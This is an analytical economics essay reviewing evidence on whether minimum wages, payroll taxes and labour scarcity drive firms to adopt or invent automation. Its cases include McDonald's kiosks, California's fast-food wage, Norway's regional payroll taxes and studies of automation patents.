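When data on machines are missing, researchers can look at which jobs disappear. Lordan and Neumark (2017), in *People Versus Machines*, studied low-skilled workers in jobs that are relatively easy to automate. A $1 increase in the minimum wage reduced the share of low-skilled workers' jobs that were automatable by 0.43 percentage points. According to a Cato Institute summary, they looked beyond teenagers and restaurant staff, the usual subjects of minimum wage research, because other groups may be more likely to hold automatable jobs and may find it harder to get similar work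 if they lose them.

Automatable jobs make up about 30% of the total, according to Mother Jones' *New Study Suggests Minimum Wage Increases Have Small Effect on Blue-Collar Jobs*, so a drop of 0.43 points lowers their share to roughly 29.6%. In a state with a million low-skilled workers, this would be a shift of about 4,300 jobs. Mother Jones considers the effect small, which is fair for a single increase of $1. The effect of an increase of $5 or more would not be small if it grows in proportion.

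The evidence for automation here is indirect because nobody observed employers installing machines. An "automatable" job is one that a machine could do, but such a job can disappear for other reasons. A factory facing higher wages may raise its prices and lose orders to a competitor abroad. It may also close, or replace two inexperienced workers with one experienced worker. The share of jobs that are automatable would also fall if employers created more jobs of other kinds.

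Comparing automatable jobs with other low-skilled jobs partly separates the effect of automation from that of lost sales. A restaurant that loses customers needs fewer cooks and cashiers, so a drop concentrated among cashiers suggests that kiosks replaced them. But automatable jobs are often in factories whose products compete with imports, while jobs that are hard to automate, such as caring for the elderly, have to be done locally. Lost sales would then also reduce automatable jobs the most, even if firms installed no new machines.

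The effect also depends on the task. Ashenfelter and Jurajda describe a 2019 study by Daniel Aaronson and Brian Phelan, who used minimum wage rises to see which low-paid jobs employers replaced with technology. They found such replacement only in jobs made up of routine mental tasks, such as taking orders or handling payments, and not in routine physical work. That seems right for the service jobs of the time, because a till can handle payments but clearing tables requires a robot that can find the plates. The finding does not easily apply to car factories, where robots have done routine physical work for decades.

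### Kiosks at McDonald's

McDonald's kiosks are one of the few cases where researchers have measured a specific machine that replaces a specific minimum-wage task. From 2016 to 2020, Ashenfelter and Jurajda had interviewers call most of the chain's American restaurants every year to ask about pay and the price of a Big Mac. From 2017, the interviewers also asked whether customers could order on a touch screen.

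Kiosks spread very fast, from about a fifth of the restaurants in 2017 to nearly three-quarters by 2019. Over the same years, states and cities raised their minimum wages many times, by different amounts and on different dates. Ashenfelter and Jurajda found no relationship between these increases and earlier kiosk adoption, although one would be expected if higher labour costs had driven the spread.

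This is strong evidence about timing within one company, because the sample is very large, the restaurants are nearly identical, and customers can see the machine being measured. But at least two explanations for the result are consistent with the theory.

One possibility is that kiosks were worth having everywhere, even where the minimum wage was low. Suppose a set of kiosks costs a restaurant $15,000 a year and saves six hours of work a day. At the federal minimum wage of $7.25, it saves about $15,900 a year, which is more than it costs. A minimum wage of $15 would roughly double the saving, but the restaurant would have reason to install the kiosks at either wage. Kiosks may also increase sales if customers order more when nobody is waiting behind them.

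The other is that McDonald's may have planned the change centrally. Franchisees own about 90% of its restaurants, but the company tightly controls how they operate. If head office decided to put kiosks everywhere because wages were rising across the country, minimum wages could have caused the whole programme and still have no relationship with which restaurants got kiosks first.

Prices also suggest that McDonald's responded to local minimum wages in these years mainly by charging more, rather than by automating. Restaurants passed on all or nearly all of the extra labour cost to customers, and the price of a Big Mac rose by about 0.14% for each 1% rise in the minimum wage. If kiosks had saved much of that cost where minimum wages rose most, competition should have kept prices there from rising so much.

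### California's $20 fast-food wage

In April 2024 California raised the minimum wage at large fast-food chains from $16 to $20 an hour, a 25% increase in one step that brought it to about 77% of the state's median wage. The industry already had a machine that could do part of the work.

Companies soon said they were automating. Harsh Ghai, who runs 140 Burger King restaurants on the West Coast, had expected to take five to ten years to install kiosks in all of them but now planned to do it within months, according to The Washington Times (2024). Sam Zietz, who heads the kiosk maker GRUBBRR, told Food On Demand that demand from restaurants was "off the charts".

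Both men have something to gain from this story, since franchise owners had a reason to warn the public about the law's costs and Zietz sells kiosks. Their statements also concern plans and enquiries, not machines installed in restaurants. Still, Ghai's statement is specific enough to take seriously as an account of one owner's timing. An industry expert interviewed by CNN (2024) thought that restaurants were adopting kiosks anyway for cost and convenience, and that the higher wage was speeding this up. The McDonald's figures support the first claim, since most of the chain's restaurants had kiosks five years before the California law.

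Stephen Owen, an economist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and his team interviewed owners and managers representing more than 100 franchise restaurants and looked at their financial and hiring records, according to UC Santa Cruz (2026). Interviews can reveal changes that official statistics miss. But all the restaurants were in California, so the study has no comparison group to show how many kiosks the same chains installed in other states, such as Texas, over the same period.

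A convincing test would compare the dates on which a chain's restaurants got kiosks inside and outside California. The main economic studies of the law measure pay, prices and staffing instead, and they disagree:

- Clemens, Edwards and colleagues (2025), in *Employment Effects of California's Fast Food Minimum Wage*, used two official series of employment data.
- Dube (2026), in *Labor Market Effects of California’s $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage*, used the same two series with different comparison methods.
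- Michael Reich, who wrote the 2010 border study with Dube and Lester, combined job adverts, payroll data and phone locations, as Fortune (2026) describes.
- Pandit (2025), in *Simply Can’t Wait*, counted phones that stayed at a restaurant for more than four hours, as a proxy for staff.

| Study | Change in pay | Change in jobs or staff |
|---|---|---|
| Clemens and colleagues | about +8% | about −3.5% after two years |
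| Dube | about +7% | between −2.0% and +1.8% |
| Reich | +11% | no loss |
| Pandit | – | −8% on site |

Dube reports the percentage change in jobs for each 1% rise in pay, so the table multiplies his range by the 7% pay increase. His results depend heavily on the comparison he uses. An ordinary difference-in-differences gives a job loss of about 1.3%, but the loss shrinks to about 0.3% when he weights the other states so that their earlier path matches California's. The disagreement is largely about how fast California's fast-food industry would have grown without the law, which nobody can observe.

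Pandit's larger figure need not contradict the others. A restaurant that splits an eight-hour shift between three people who each work under three hours employs more people, but his count includes none of their phones. So his 8% could reflect fewer staff, shorter shifts or both.

Marginal Revolution's *The CA Minimum Wage Increase* (2026), a post on an economics blog, argues that even a definite loss of jobs would not mean that kiosks had replaced people, because higher prices can explain the loss. *The Effects of California's $20 Fast Food Minimum Wage on Prices* (Clemens, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found that restaurant prices in California rose by 3.3% to 3.6% relative to other states. An estimate that demand falls by 0.8% for each 1% rise in price suggests that fast-food restaurants sold about 4% less. Their employment fell by about 3.2%, on the estimate that the post uses. On these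 figures, staff per meal rose slightly, whereas automation should have made it fall.

The match is suggestive, but it depends heavily on the 0.8. If demand falls by only 0.4% for each 1% rise in price, sales fell by about 2%, and something else must explain the remaining 1.2% drop in jobs. Kiosks are an obvious candidate. Clemens and colleagues think changes in how restaurants produce their food probably account for part of the price increase, so they do not treat production methods as fixed. Reich found that prices rose by only 1.5%, or six cents on a $4 item, but he measured them on DoorDash, a delivery app, where they may not move in step with prices at the counter.

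Staff per meal is also an imperfect measure of kiosk use. A restaurant that installs kiosks may move its cashiers to the kitchen or to packing delivery orders, so machines take over the cashiers' main task while the number of employees stays the same. The California evidence is therefore consistent with anything from no extra kiosks to quite a lot. It does weigh against the claim that the $20 wage led restaurants to quickly replace a large part of their workforce with machines.

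### Small job losses and more machines

Broader research on minimum wages often finds small effects on employment. Dube calculates that across 27 increases in state minimum wages since 2010, the median effect was a 0.02% fall in jobs for each 1% rise in the affected workers' pay. On that estimate, a 10% pay rise would eliminate one job in 500. Ashenfelter and Jurajda cite two studies of restaurant chains' payroll records that found no significant effect on jobs or hours, even in restaurants where the minimum wage raised costs a lot.

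These findings are hard to reconcile with mass automation, but they are compatible with the factory results. Suppose that a minimum wage increase leads 16 more factories in every 10,000 to adopt robots, and that each then cuts a tenth of its staff. Total factory employment would fall by 0.016%, too little for any employment survey to detect. An 8% increase in robot adoption can therefore have very little effect on the number of jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not estimate what happened to the workers, and Robert Seamans, one of the team, said in NYU Stern's *Minimum Wage Hikes Accelerate the Robot Revolution* that the research "does not imply that minimum wages are inherently harmful".

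Higher wages can also offset part of their own cost, because fewer workers leave and employers spend less on recruitment and training. Dube found that the rate at which people left fast-food jobs in California fell by 1.7% to 4.2% for each 1% rise in pay, so a 7% pay rise would reduce it by roughly 12% to 29%.

Suppose a restaurant replaces each worker once a year on average, at $2,000 per replacement. If 20% fewer workers leave, it saves $400 per worker per year. A 7% pay rise on $16 an hour costs about $2,300 a year for a full-time worker, so the full labour cost per worker rises by about $1,900. The case for a kiosk therefore improves by less than it would from the pay rise alone. The saving from lower turnover would be bigger for jobs that take longer to learn.

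Dube sees this as a sign that fast-food employers have some power to set wages. If so, a moderate minimum wage could, in theory, make it cheaper to hire an additional worker and so discourage automation. Nobody has directly shown this effect on automation. It could explain some of the null results, but they could also arise because kiosks were worth buying at any wage or because small firms could not afford robots.

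The timing of the losses also complicates the evidence. In one of the two official series, Clemens and colleagues' estimated loss grew from 1.5% after one year to about 3.5% after two. Slow automation would produce this pattern, since a chain can change its prices overnight but needs longer to install kiosks and redesign its kitchens. In the other series, the loss was already 3% after one year and barely grew, which better fits a quick response to higher prices. Dube's data run only to the third quarter of 2025, about a year and a half after the increase. None of these figures would yet reflect a restaurant's plan to replace its equipment in 2028.

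## What happened to automation after payroll taxes changed

Employers pay payroll tax on skilled machine operators as well as cleaners, while a minimum wage applies only at the bottom of the pay scale, so a change in payroll tax should affect more of the jobs that industrial machines can do. The best evidence comes from Norway, where a payroll tax rise led large firms to buy more automation equipment. Both large and medium-sized firms there employed fewer people. Studies of Finland, Sweden and China measured machinery less directly, and their results do not all agree.

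### Norway's regional tax rates

Since the 1970s, Norwegian employers have paid less payroll tax on workers who live in remote areas, because the government wanted to stop those areas from losing population. In 2003 the rate ranged from 14.1% in the central regions to zero in the far north. The rate depended on where the worker lived, not where the firm was, so neighbouring firms could pay different average rates.

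In 1999 the court of the European Free Trade Association (EFTA) ruled that these discounts broke European market rules, which Norway follows without being an EU member. The government agreed in 2003 to phase them out everywhere except the far north. In 2004 it raised the 10.6% rate straight to 14.1% and began raising the 5.1% and 6.4% rates in steps that were due to reach 14.1% by 2007. Before they did, the EFTA Surveillance Authority, which enforces the rules, decided in July 2006 that new guidelines on regional aid allowed the discounts, and the old rates returned in January 2007. Neither decision was related to how businesses in remote areas were doing, so this is close to an ideal natural experiment.

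Ku and colleagues followed 11,868 private firms from 1999 to 2010. They used the home addresses of each firm's 2003 staff to calculate how much its average tax rate was due to rise by 2007. They counted a firm as affected if the expected rise was at least three percentage points. The 2,016 affected firms faced an average rise of 6.1 points, compared with 0.3 points for the 9,852 comparison firms. Because the calculation used only the 2003 staff, a firm could not change groups by hiring people who lived elsewhere.

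The sample leaves out firms with a yearly wage bill below 3 million kroner (about $424,000). The government refunded up to 270,000 kroner of the tax increase per firm each year, which largely protected small firms. Bigger firms used up the refund on their existing staff, so it did not lower the cost of hiring one more person.

### Fewer hires and slightly more machines

Firms did not pass the tax on to their workers. When Ku and colleagues tracked the same people over time, pay at affected firms fell by at most 1% relative to the comparison group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Passing on the whole tax would have lowered pay by about 5.8%.

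Employment at the affected firms fell by about 6%, without mass layoffs. People who already worked there in 2003 were no more likely to be out of work during the next three years than people at the comparison firms. About 60% of the decline by 2006 came from existing plants hiring fewer people, and most of the rest came from firms opening fewer new plants.

The share of affected firms that imported automation equipment rose by about two percentage points, from 23% before the reform. This category includes industrial robots, but the most common items were instruments that regulate industrial processes. The share of firms importing goods of any kind did not clearly change, so the rise does not seem to reflect a general shift toward foreign suppliers.

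Two extra importers of automation equipment in every hundred firms cannot explain a 6% fall in employment. Even if each had employed half as many people, total employment would have fallen by only about 1%. The count certainly misses some automation, because it records only whether a firm imported any of this equipment in a given year. A factory that went from one imported robot to twenty would look unchanged. But much of the job loss may have come from firms hiring less because labour cost more.

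The automation estimate is also less certain than the employment one. Its year-by-year figures have wide confidence intervals. When Ku and colleagues used the exact size of each firm's expected tax rise instead of dividing firms into two groups, the employment effect hardly changed, but the automation effect shrank by nearly half and was no longer statistically significant. The tax probably increased automation, but the amount is quite uncertain.

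The R&D figures give some support to the idea that firms were looking for ways to save labour. Among firms that did any R&D, spending rose by about 23% and the number of research staff by about 22%. But the share of firms doing any R&D fell by seven points, from about 48%. Firms became more likely to report new production methods (up 7.6 points, from 39%) and innovations that reduced labour costs (up 7.3 points, from 19%), though both of these estimates are imprecise. New products did not become more common, which is consistent with firms trying to save labour.

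Norway introduced a tax credit for R&D in 2002, worth 20% of the cost of approved projects up to a limit. Affected and comparison firms could both claim it, so it does not explain the difference between them. But it made research cheaper just as labour became more expensive, so the same payroll tax rise would probably produce less research in a country without such a credit.

### More output per worker, but few real savings

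Output per worker at the affected firms rose by about 6%. Total factor productivity, which measures output relative to all the labour and capital a firm uses, rose by only about 0.4%. So nearly all of the gain came from more capital per worker, or perhaps from a change in who the workers were, rather than from better ways of working. This is what one would expect from so-so automation.

Investment per worker rose by about 14%, but nearly half of that rise is due to firms having fewer workers, which makes it weaker evidence of automation. Total investment rose by about 7%, and that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change.

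The labour share fell by about 5%, so a firm that had paid 70% of its value added to workers would now pay about 66.5%. The labour share includes payroll tax, which makes the fall more striking while the tax was high. A firm with fixed technology and an elasticity of substitution below one should have seen its labour share rise. However, pay barely moved, so the fall in the labour share is largely the same result as the rise in output per worker, and the two should not count as separate evidence.

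Workers who kept their jobs gained little from the higher productivity. Their pay grew no faster than that of workers who stayed at comparison firms, even after the tax came back down.

### Why only large firms automated

Ku and colleagues split the firms at a yearly wage bill of about $750,000. Affected firms above that line had 58 full-time workers on average, and those below it had 20.

| Change relative to comparison firms | Large firms | Medium-sized firms |
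|---|---|---|
| Employment | −6.8% | −4.6% |
| Share importing automation equipment | +3.6 points | −0.7 points |
| R&D spending | +27% | −63% |
| Output per worker | +7.0% | +3.2% |
| Labour share | −6.9% | −2.5% |

Large firms accounted for all of the extra automation. Automation fell slightly at medium-sized firms, but the change is indistinguishable from zero. This matches the prediction that fixed costs and limited credit limit automation at smaller firms. R&D fell sharply at medium-sized firms, but few of them did any to begin with.

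The table also allows a rough estimate of how many jobs were lost to automation. If medium-sized firms show what happens when labour becomes more expensive and firms don't automate, then automation accounts for the remaining 2.2 points of the large firms' loss, or about a third. This estimate is speculative because the difference in job losses between the two groups is not statistically significant.

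Until 2010, a Finnish employer paid a higher payroll tax rate if its yearly depreciation (the wear on its equipment and buildings that it deducted from taxable profit) exceeded €50,500 and came to at least 10% of its wage bill. The government introduced the rule in 1973 to support firms that relied on labour. Benzarti and Harju (2021), in *Using Payroll Tax Variation to Unpack the Black Box of Firm-Level Production*, compared small firms just above the threshold with small firms just below it, leaving out any so close to it that they had probably adjusted their accounts to avoid the higher rate.

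The payroll tax rate was about 2.6 percentage points higher above the threshold. Workers' earnings were the same on both sides, but firms above it had about 9% fewer employees and spent 18% less on machines and equipment. They employed about 21% fewer manual workers and slightly more senior staff. These gaps disappeared after 2010, when the government replaced the system with a single rate, so other differences between the firms are unlikely to explain them.

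Higher labour costs seem to have led to less machinery here, the opposite of what happened in large Norwegian firms. Benzarti and Harju think the firms may have wanted to replace workers with machines but lacked the cash after paying the tax. But the few firms that did research spent 24% more on it, which is odd if they were short of cash, since research is usually easy to cut.

The size of the drop in machinery spending is also hard to explain by a shortage of cash. A typical firm near the threshold had a wage bill of about €104,000 and spent about €47,000 a year on machinery. The extra tax cost the firm roughly €2,700 a year, but the firm cut its machinery spending by roughly €8,500. A shortage of cash could cause a cut that large only if each euro of the firm's own money allowed it to borrow two or three more.

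Benzarti and Harju cite lower labour costs relative to total assets above the threshold as evidence that firms did replace labour. If workers and machines were useful only in fixed proportions, this ratio should have stayed the same. But firms on either side of the threshold have almost the same depreciation, so they probably have similar amounts of capital. The ratio would then fall whenever employment did, even if no firm had automated. *Higher payroll tax rates lead to substantial employment responses* (2021), a summary from VATT, the Finnish research institute where Harju works, concludes that the results do not fit with large substitution between capital and labour.

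A simpler reason not to expect automation in Finland is that the rule penalised machinery. A firm above the threshold could return to the lower rate by letting its depreciation fall, which meant buying less equipment. An ordinary payroll tax creates no such incentive. The Finnish firms were also very small, and most would have been below the cutoff for the Norwegian sample. The study is good evidence that a payroll tax can cause low-skilled people to lose their jobs without any automation, but weak evidence about how an ordinary payroll tax affects investment in machines.

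### Why the effects outlasted the tax

After Norway restored the old rates in 2007, employment at the affected firms was still about 6% lower relative to the comparison group over the next four years, though this estimate is less precise than the one for the reform years. Output per worker and investment per worker stayed higher.

Ku and colleagues attribute this to a lasting change in how firms produced. Lower taxes would not return the money firms had already spent on equipment and research.

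Automation probably isn't the whole explanation, because medium-sized firms also seem to have stayed smaller, even though they did not increase their imports of automation equipment. Their 4.6% job loss is an average over 2004 to 2010, and taxes were back to normal for the last four of those years. If their employment had recovered fully in 2007, they would have had to lose nearly 11% of their jobs in the first three years to produce that average. That is unlikely, because large firms lost far less.

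Firms may be slow to grow back. The affected firms had shrunk mainly by not hiring, so to recover they would have had to recruit more people than usual. A company that decided against a new plant in 2005 might also have lost the potential customers to a competitor by 2007. Either would keep employment down even if firms had not automated.

The customs records cannot show whether the rise in automation imports faded after 2007, because the main estimate averages all the years from 2004 to 2010 and the yearly estimates are too imprecise. Even if the rise did fade, the machines that firms had already imported would still be in use.

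### Stricter collection in China

A government can also raise the payroll taxes firms pay by enforcing existing law. In China, social insurance contributions are roughly 35% of wages and raised 9.1 trillion yuan in 2025, according to Caixin Global's *China's Drive to Shore Up Social Security Funds Brings a Payroll Shock* (2026). Many employers have paid less than they owe. If such a firm has to start paying in full, its labour costs can rise much more than the Norwegian firms' did.

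Researchers studying earlier rounds of enforcement have mostly examined whether firms paid. Tang and Feng (2021), in *Collecting system and payroll tax compliance*, found that a change in the collection system around 2000 made firms about five percentage points more likely to participate and raised the rate they actually paid. The results don't show whether firms automated in response.

China passed a stricter Social Insurance Law that took effect in 2011. *Navigating climate uncertainty*, a study of social security contributions and employment, argues that firms could not cut wages enough to offset the cost and would therefore turn to advanced machinery and automated production lines. This is plausible and follows the usual theory of substitution, but firms had cheaper options. Li, Liu and Wang, in *Whack-A-Mole Effect*, found that labour-intensive firms, which were the most exposed to the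 law, responded by avoiding more tax. The effect was stronger among firms short of money, which are also the least able to afford a production line.

Evasion has since become harder. In 2025 China's top court invalidated private agreements in which workers and employers opt out of contributions. Malay Mail's *China pushes firms, workers to fully pay into social insurance* (2025) quotes a lawyer who says the tax system can now detect mismatches between declared wages and contributions in real time. Exporters told Reuters that they had to show proof of contributions to exhibit at the Canton Fair, a large trade show, though the organisers accepted salary records instead. If enforcement stays strict, researchers could compare firms that used to underpay with similar firms that always paid, which would be a much larger test than Norway's. They would have to allow for firms that close or move workers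 off the books.

### Whether a tax cut reverses automation

The Norwegian reversal suggests that a payroll tax cut does not bring back jobs lost to an earlier tax rise, at least within four years. It is weaker evidence about the effect of an ordinary tax cut, because many of the Norwegian firms had just adapted to expensive labour, while firms that haven't yet bought machines can still decide against them.

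Sweden cut its employer payroll tax from 31% to 15% for workers aged 26 or younger. If the wage stays the same, this makes a young worker about 12% cheaper to employ. Saez, Schoefer and Seim (2019) found in *Payroll Taxes, Firm Behavior, and Rent Sharing* that the employment rate of young people rose by two to three percentage points. They attribute most of the increase to fewer young workers leaving or losing their jobs.

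Firms that had employed many young people before the reform received the most money from it, and they increased their capital as well as their workforce, sales and profits. The effects seem to have been stronger in firms that had trouble borrowing, so the extra cash probably mattered in addition to the lower cost of labour. If so, a payroll tax cut can help firms buy machines while also reducing their need for them.

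Firms can add capital without automating more. A bakery that uses its tax savings to open a second shop buys more ovens and hires more bakers, but no machine takes over anyone's work. The Swedish result is evidence against the idea that cheaper labour makes firms reduce their capital, but it cannot show which tasks machines performed.

A Chinese reform provides a more direct test. In 2016, 20 provinces and large cities cut the employer's pension contribution from 20–22% of wages by one or two percentage points. Dou and Liu (2025), in *Does the reform of the phased reduction of the pension insurance contribution*, compared listed companies in these places with those in places that kept their old rates. After the cut, fixed assets per worker fell by about 4% and the labour share rose by about 2.5%. The task model predicts both changes if lower labour costs slow automation.

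The size of the effect is hard to believe, however. The contribution rate that companies paid fell by only 0.44 percentage points, which made labour about 0.4% cheaper. A 4% fall in capital per worker would therefore imply an elasticity of substitution of around ten, while most estimates are below one. The estimate is also statistically consistent with no effect. Places that started at 20% could cut the rate only if their pension funds held more than nine months of payments, so their economies may have been changing in other ways too.

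Fixed assets include buildings, and assets per worker also fall when a company hires more people. The Chinese tax cut may therefore have slowed automation, but the figures don't show that it did. There is better evidence that tax rises speed up automation in large firms than that tax cuts reverse it.

### How incidence decides the answer

For the worker on $35,360 a year in the break-even example, a payroll tax cut of five percentage points is worth $1,768 a year. If the employer keeps all of it, the most the firm can afford to pay for the machine falls by about $7,700. Britain's official forecaster expects workers to bear 76% of the 2025 payroll tax increase there. If the same share of the cut goes to higher pay, the limit falls by about $1,800.

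In all three Nordic studies, employers bore most or all of the tax, at least when researchers compared affected workers with others. The Norwegian result is particularly informative because the tax rate depended on where the worker lived. A worker in a remote area could not avoid a pay cut by moving to an employer with a lower rate, since other employers would owe the same rate on that worker. Small firms were the exception because they received a refund. They provided almost half of all jobs, so competition from them may have helped keep wages up.

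Benzarti and Harju found no effect on earnings at any pay level, even among people who earned far more than the minimum pay set by Finnish collective agreements for their industry. Those minimums are therefore unlikely to explain why employers did not pass the tax on to workers through lower wages. The higher tax also applied to all of a firm's workers and did not change their benefits, so employers could not have kept wages steady to avoid paying similar colleagues differently. That is a possible explanation in Sweden, where the tax depended on age.

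In Sweden, the pay of young workers did not rise relative to that of slightly older ones, even after six years. But Saez and colleagues also found that firms with many young workers raised pay for all their staff, so some of the tax cut did reach workers. Comparing the two age groups misses this increase because both received it. The raises also made older workers at these firms slightly more expensive to employ.

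Incidence could also give tax rises a larger effect on automation than tax cuts. Employers rarely cut pay, so a rise could keep labour expensive long enough for firms to buy machines, while an equal cut could soon turn into higher wages. The evidence for this is thin. Pay at the affected Norwegian firms began to rise after the 2007 cut, but by less than 1%, which may be due to chance.

Wages have more time to adjust over longer periods. *Automation and Taxation* (2021) found no evidence that changes in tax systems had driven excessive automation in Europe. This is consistent with workers eventually bearing most payroll taxes, but country-level data may also be too crude to detect an effect that appeared in 2% of Norwegian firms.

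## Whether dear labour leads to new automation inventions

The Norwegian firms that imported more equipment after the payroll tax rise were buying existing machines. This kind of adoption stops once every firm that can profit from a machine owns one. Invention can go on much longer because a new machine gives other engineers something to build on. Firms whose labour costs never changed can also buy the new machine.

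Induced innovation is the idea that dear labour leads people to invent labour-saving machines. John Hicks proposed it in 1932, and in 1962 H. J. Habakkuk argued that scarce labour had made technology advance faster in nineteenth-century America than in Britain. *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change* (San, 2021) explains why theory alone cannot settle whether they were right. A tomato harvester lets a farm pick the same crop with fewer people, so it is worth most when workers are scarce. But a new fertiliser raises what each worker produces, so it is worth less when there are fewer workers. Scarce labour should therefore lead to more new kinds of harvester and perhaps fewer new fertilisers.

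### Which patents count as automation

The most thorough test is by Hémous, Olsen and colleagues (2025), in *Induced Automation Innovation*. They studied patents for machinery, such as machine tools and textile machines. They first had to separate machines that replace workers from machines that only use less energy or break down less often. The wording of a single patent is a poor guide to this difference, because two inventors can describe the same device in different terms.

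Patent offices also give each patent technology codes, such as the one for the controls of mechanical arms. Hémous and colleagues, in a fuller 2024 manuscript, searched about 268,000 European machinery applications for terms such as "robot", "numerical control" and "labor". For each code, they calculated the share of patents containing at least one of these terms. They labelled a code as automation if its share was above 48%, which covers the top 5% of the detailed machinery codes. Any patent worldwide with such a code counts as an automation patent.

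This method mislabels some individual patents, but the codes seem to identify machines that replace people. Between 1980 and 1998, the labour share and the amount of routine work both fell faster in American manufacturing industries that used more automation-heavy machinery. The method covers only machinery, so it leaves out nearly all office software.

### The wages that an inventor's customers pay

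A company that designs robots for sale cares mainly about what its customers pay their workers. Hémous and colleagues had no list of customers, so they inferred each company's markets from where it had applied for patents. A patent protects an invention only in the country that grants it, and applications are expensive, so companies mostly apply where they expect to sell. The researchers used patents from 1971 to 1994 to estimate a weight for each country's importance to each of 3,236 companies, then combined these weights with labour costs in 41 countries.

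Suppose a machine maker's weights are 50% for Germany, 30% for the United States and 20% for France, and labour costs about the same in all three. If the cost of low-skilled labour rises by 10% in France, the average labour cost facing the company's customers rises by 2%. That average doesn't change for a rival from the same home country that sells nothing in France. If expensive labour encourages invention, the first company should file more automation patents than its rival about two years later. Comparing companies from the same country removes the effect of anything that applies to them all equally, such as a tax break for research at home.

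The published estimate is that a 1% rise in customers' low-skilled labour costs leads to 2% to 5% more automation patents. The company in the example would file 4% to 10% more. The manuscript breaks the results down further:

| 1% rise in customers' costs | Automation patents | Other machinery patents |
|---|---|---|
| Low-skilled labour, all countries | +2.2% to +3.6% | +0.3% to +1.7% |
| Low-skilled labour, foreign countries only | +4.2% to +5.3% | +1.1% to +1.7% |
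| High-skilled labour, all countries | −1.6% to −2.8% | −0.7% to +0.3% |
| Minimum wage, all countries | +1.8% to +2.2% | – |
| Minimum wage, foreign countries only | +1.4% to +2.6% | – |

The last column gives the best reason to believe that wages caused the increase. If the cause had been that customers were doing well, the same companies should have invented more machinery of every kind. Almost none of the estimates for other machinery differ clearly from zero. The foreign estimates are imprecise, though, so the contrast is less sharp for them.

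The minimum wage results cover only 22 countries, and one of the three foreign estimates could easily be due to chance. The size of the estimates is also puzzling, as it was for American robot adoption. If a 1% rise in the minimum wage raises low-skilled factory pay by, say, 0.3%, an elasticity of 2 with respect to the minimum wage implies an elasticity of nearly 7 with respect to pay itself, well above the direct estimates. These results seem safer as evidence that minimum wages encourage automation inventions than as a measure of how much.

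More expensive high-skilled labour has the opposite effect, probably because firms need skilled people to program and maintain the machines. Payroll taxes usually apply to both low- and high-skilled workers. If both become 1% more expensive, the estimates for all countries range from 0.6% fewer automation patents to 2.1% more. A payroll tax may therefore encourage much less invention than a minimum wage that adds as much to the cost of low-skilled work. Large Norwegian firms raised their research spending after the payroll tax rise, but they were users of machines and had a new tax credit for research. AI invention might respond differently, since AI can replace some high-skilled work. *Rising Wages Drive Innovation in Automation Technology*, from UZH News, reports that the researchers want this studied further.

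These percentages amount to few extra patents for most of the companies. The median company filed two automation patents in 15 years. A company at the 99th percentile filed 194, so a 4% increase would give it about eight more.

Inventors also learn from each other, which can enlarge the effect over time. Hémous and colleagues simulated a permanent 10% fall in the pay of high-skilled workers relative to low-skilled ones worldwide. In the simulation, automation's share of machinery patents rose by an average of 4.3 percentage points between 1997 and 2011, and more than half of the increase came from companies building on earlier inventions. The simulation leaves out the effect of the new machines on wages, so it is not a forecast.

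### American minimum wages and patents

Nain and Wang (2021), in *The Effect of Labor Cost on Labor-Saving Innovation*, looked for the same effect within the United States. Their Cato Institute summary of later results covers state and federal minimum wage rises between 1987 and 2017. After larger rises, firms headquartered in the state applied for more automation patents over the next two years, while the number of other patents they applied for did not change.

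The pattern held when Nain and Wang compared firms in neighbouring counties across a state border, and when they used only federal minimum-wage increases. It was strongest in industries with many minimum-wage workers or a lot of routine work. Small manufacturing and information firms accounted for the increase in automation inventions. Their customers are more likely to be local, so a state's minimum wage should matter more to these firms than to a global robot maker.

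There are two reasons to be cautious about Nain and Wang's finding. They identified automation patents by terms that included "automatic", whereas Hémous and colleagues avoided counting that word on its own because it also appears in phrases like "automatic transmission". And an earlier version of their paper, *The Effect of Labor Cost on Innovation* (Nain and Wang, 2020), found that patenting fell after minimum wage rises, though by less at firms developing technology that reduces the need for unskilled labour. Both versions suggest a shift toward labour-saving inventions, but they differ on whether the number of such inventions rises.

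Nain and Wang also found that, after minimum wage rises, 10% more automation patents were associated with a fall of 1.6 percentage points in the share of jobs held by workers without any college education who did routine tasks. Those workers' share of total pay fell by 1.2 points. Industries whose tasks are hard to automate showed no such relationship, which makes automation a plausible cause. But new patents usually take time to become working machines, so some of these workers may have lost their jobs to older machines that employers bought during the same years.

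### The end of the Bracero programme

Labour can also become scarce without a change in the pay the law requires. From 1942 to 1964, the Bracero agreements let Mexican labourers work on American farms for a few weeks or months at a time. The US government ended the programme in December 1964 to improve pay and employment for American farm workers, excluding almost half a million people. Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2018), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, found no sign that the policy achieved either aim.

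Clemens, Lewis and Postel calculate that excluding the Braceros should have raised wages by about 12% in a state where they made up 30% of seasonal workers, if farms had kept their old methods and equipment. But wages in the most affected states rose no faster than elsewhere. One reason is that some growers mechanized. A tomato harvester that roughly doubled each worker's output had existed since the late 1950s, but few growers used it. After the exclusion, California's growers adopted it very quickly, while growers in Ohio, where the exclusion had no effect, did not. No comparable machine existed for crops such as lettuce and strawberries, and production of most of those crops fell in the affected states.

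The wage and employment findings are disputed. Kaestner (2020) argues in *Revisiting the Bracero Guest Worker Reforms* that the underlying data have serious problems. Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2020) reply in *Comment on Kaestner* that their original paper already contained the relevant checks and that Kaestner did not reanalyse their data. Even if Kaestner is right about wages, the spread of the tomato harvester would still need an explanation.

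San studied invention in the same episode by searching harvesting patents for the names of 16 crops. Foreign workers had provided from 2% of seasonal labour in tobacco to 55% in lettuce. After the programme ended, patents for a crop rose by about 3.3% for each extra percentage point of its labour that foreign workers had provided. The increase peaked within three or four years and lasted for at least 15. The speed suggests that some inventors had designs nearly ready, but those designs alone could hardly have kept patenting high for so long.

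The type of invention also fits the theory. Patents increased most for harvesting, which took about half of all labour hours. Patents for working the soil, which needed far less labour, did not increase. But the new technology did not make up for the loss of workers, and land values fell in the counties that had depended most on Braceros.

So inventors respond when labour becomes scarce, even if no law raises its price. That supports the mechanism behind induced innovation, but it does not tell us how much a minimum wage or payroll tax would do. A farm facing a higher minimum wage can still hire people if it pays them more. A lettuce grower in 1965 risked leaving the crop in the field, which is a stronger reason to want a machine. Ku and colleagues distinguish between fewer available workers and a higher price for the same workers, and their Norwegian study isolates the effect of the higher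 price. We also cannot convert San's 3.3% into an effect per 1% of labour cost if farm wages did not measurably rise.

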